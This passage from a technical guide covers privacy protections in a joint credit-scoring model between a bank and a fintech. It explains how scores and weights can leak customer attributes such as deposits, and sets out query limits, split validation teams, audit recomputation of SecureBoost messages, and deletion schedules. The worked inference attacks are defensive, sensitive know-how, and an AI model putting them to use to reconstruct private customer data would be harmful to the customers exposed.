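The firms should set the pass mark before they see the results. They might require the attacker's error to be at least half of the error from guessing. With the three unrelated attributes above, an attacker with exact scores has 82 per cent of the guessing error, so the system passes. If each pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 26 per cent and the system fails. The one-half threshold is a judgement, and a pass shows only that the tested attacks failed.

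To test its exposure, the bank can give an independent tester the labels of 100 customers and every message that the fintech would receive. The tester works on the fintech's premises and counts how many more defaulters they can find among the other customers by using the messages as well as the fintech's attributes. Overall accuracy would be misleading because most customers repay. Both firms should repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model or change the attributes.

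### Limits on scoring

The fintech can require each applicant to approve the request in its app before it contributes to a score, so the bank cannot quietly score its whole customer list. A daily limit based on the expected number of applications is a weaker substitute, because the bank could use any unused part of the limit to score people who have not applied.

Storing the first answer protects against repeated requests, but updating it creates another leak. Suppose an applicant's total falls from −1.6 to −2.1 between two requests and the bank's own data have not changed. If the weight on deposits is −0.25 per thousand, the bank can infer that deposits rose by 2,000, provided purchases stayed the same. The fintech should therefore update a stored score only when the applicant applies again.

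Rounding scores to two decimals is a reasonable compromise for many loans, but it gives little protection against Luo and colleagues' generator, so old scores remain a risk. The bank cannot delete them, because it needs them to check the model and answer disputes, but it can restrict who can combine them with the model's weights.

### Hiding the model from a bank that must validate it

Withholding the weights is a strong defence against equation-solving attacks, but a bank needs to know that a model is sound before using it to make lending decisions. The bank's validators may want to confirm that higher deposits lower the predicted risk and that no single attribute dominates.

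A validator who can't see the weights can still work them out by testing the model. The validator could ask for the score of an invented applicant with deposits of 5,000, then change the deposits to 8,000. If the total falls by 0.75, the weight is −0.25 per thousand. A few more queries give the other weights. Even confirming only the signs of the weights can reveal too much if the fintech has only one attribute. Rassouli and colleagues showed that a bank with the signs, the attribute's range and many scores can estimate the attribute's values.

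The bank can divide the work between two teams. One sees the weights and tests the model on invented applicants. The other sees real scores and later repayments, and checks whether about 5 per cent of borrowers default when the model predicts 5 per cent. Neither team needs both the weights and the real scores, which together expose deposits. But this separation depends on the bank's access controls, and a dispute over one refusal may require someone to see both. The fintech could insist on an outside validator instead, although the bank would then rely on a model that its own staff could not fully examine.

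Neither arrangement gives much protection when the fintech contributes only one or two attributes. The fintech should add more or tell its customers that the bank will learn the ones it contributes.

### Monitoring and audit rights

The Chinese specification requires a record of each message that includes at least the time, the other party and the cryptographic algorithm. A joint credit project should also log the number of customers, the batch size, the purpose and the software version. Such a log would show unusual requests but not codes hidden inside encrypted numbers.

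An auditor can find those codes by recomputing some of the messages. In SecureBoost, the bank would keep the random numbers it used for encryption, and the fintech would keep only a hash of each message it received. The auditor encrypts the correct gradients with the same random numbers and checks that the result matches the fintech's hash. If the bank tampered with 10 of 100 trees and the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of catching it is about 90 per cent. If it tampered with only one tree, the chance is 20 per cent. The auditor sees the bank's labels, so it must be independent of the fintech.

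This method cannot detect a bank that follows the protocol and later trains an inverse network on its own computers. To detect this, the fintech needs the right to inspect where the bank stores embeddings and scores, the list of people with access, and the records of programs run on them. The contract should also ban reconstruction and require each firm to report attempts by its staff. These controls mostly deter people who think they might be caught, and nobody has measured how well they work in joint credit projects.

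### The end of the contract

A fintech that keeps its trained bottom model needs only a few dozen known labels to turn it into a model that predicts defaults, as Fu and colleagues showed. A bank that keeps the embeddings can attack them whenever a better method appears. The firms should agree on deletion dates before training starts, and delete embeddings after each training round rather than at the end of the contract. Embedding files are small, so many copies may otherwise accumulate.

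The final deletion list should cover the models, matched customer lists, returned gradients, keys, backups and any copies with suppliers. The bank must keep some records by law, such as the scores and reasons for refused loans, but it can store those separately and delete them when the legal period ends. An auditor can check the known storage locations but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy.

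Secret sharing makes part of this easier. If the firms never reassembled the model's weights, the fintech can delete its shares and leave the bank with random numbers, even without the bank's cooperation. If the decryption key was split, the fintech can delete its share of the key to make stored encrypted messages unreadable, as long as the encryption remains secure. Neither method can take back a score or an embedding that the bank has already read.
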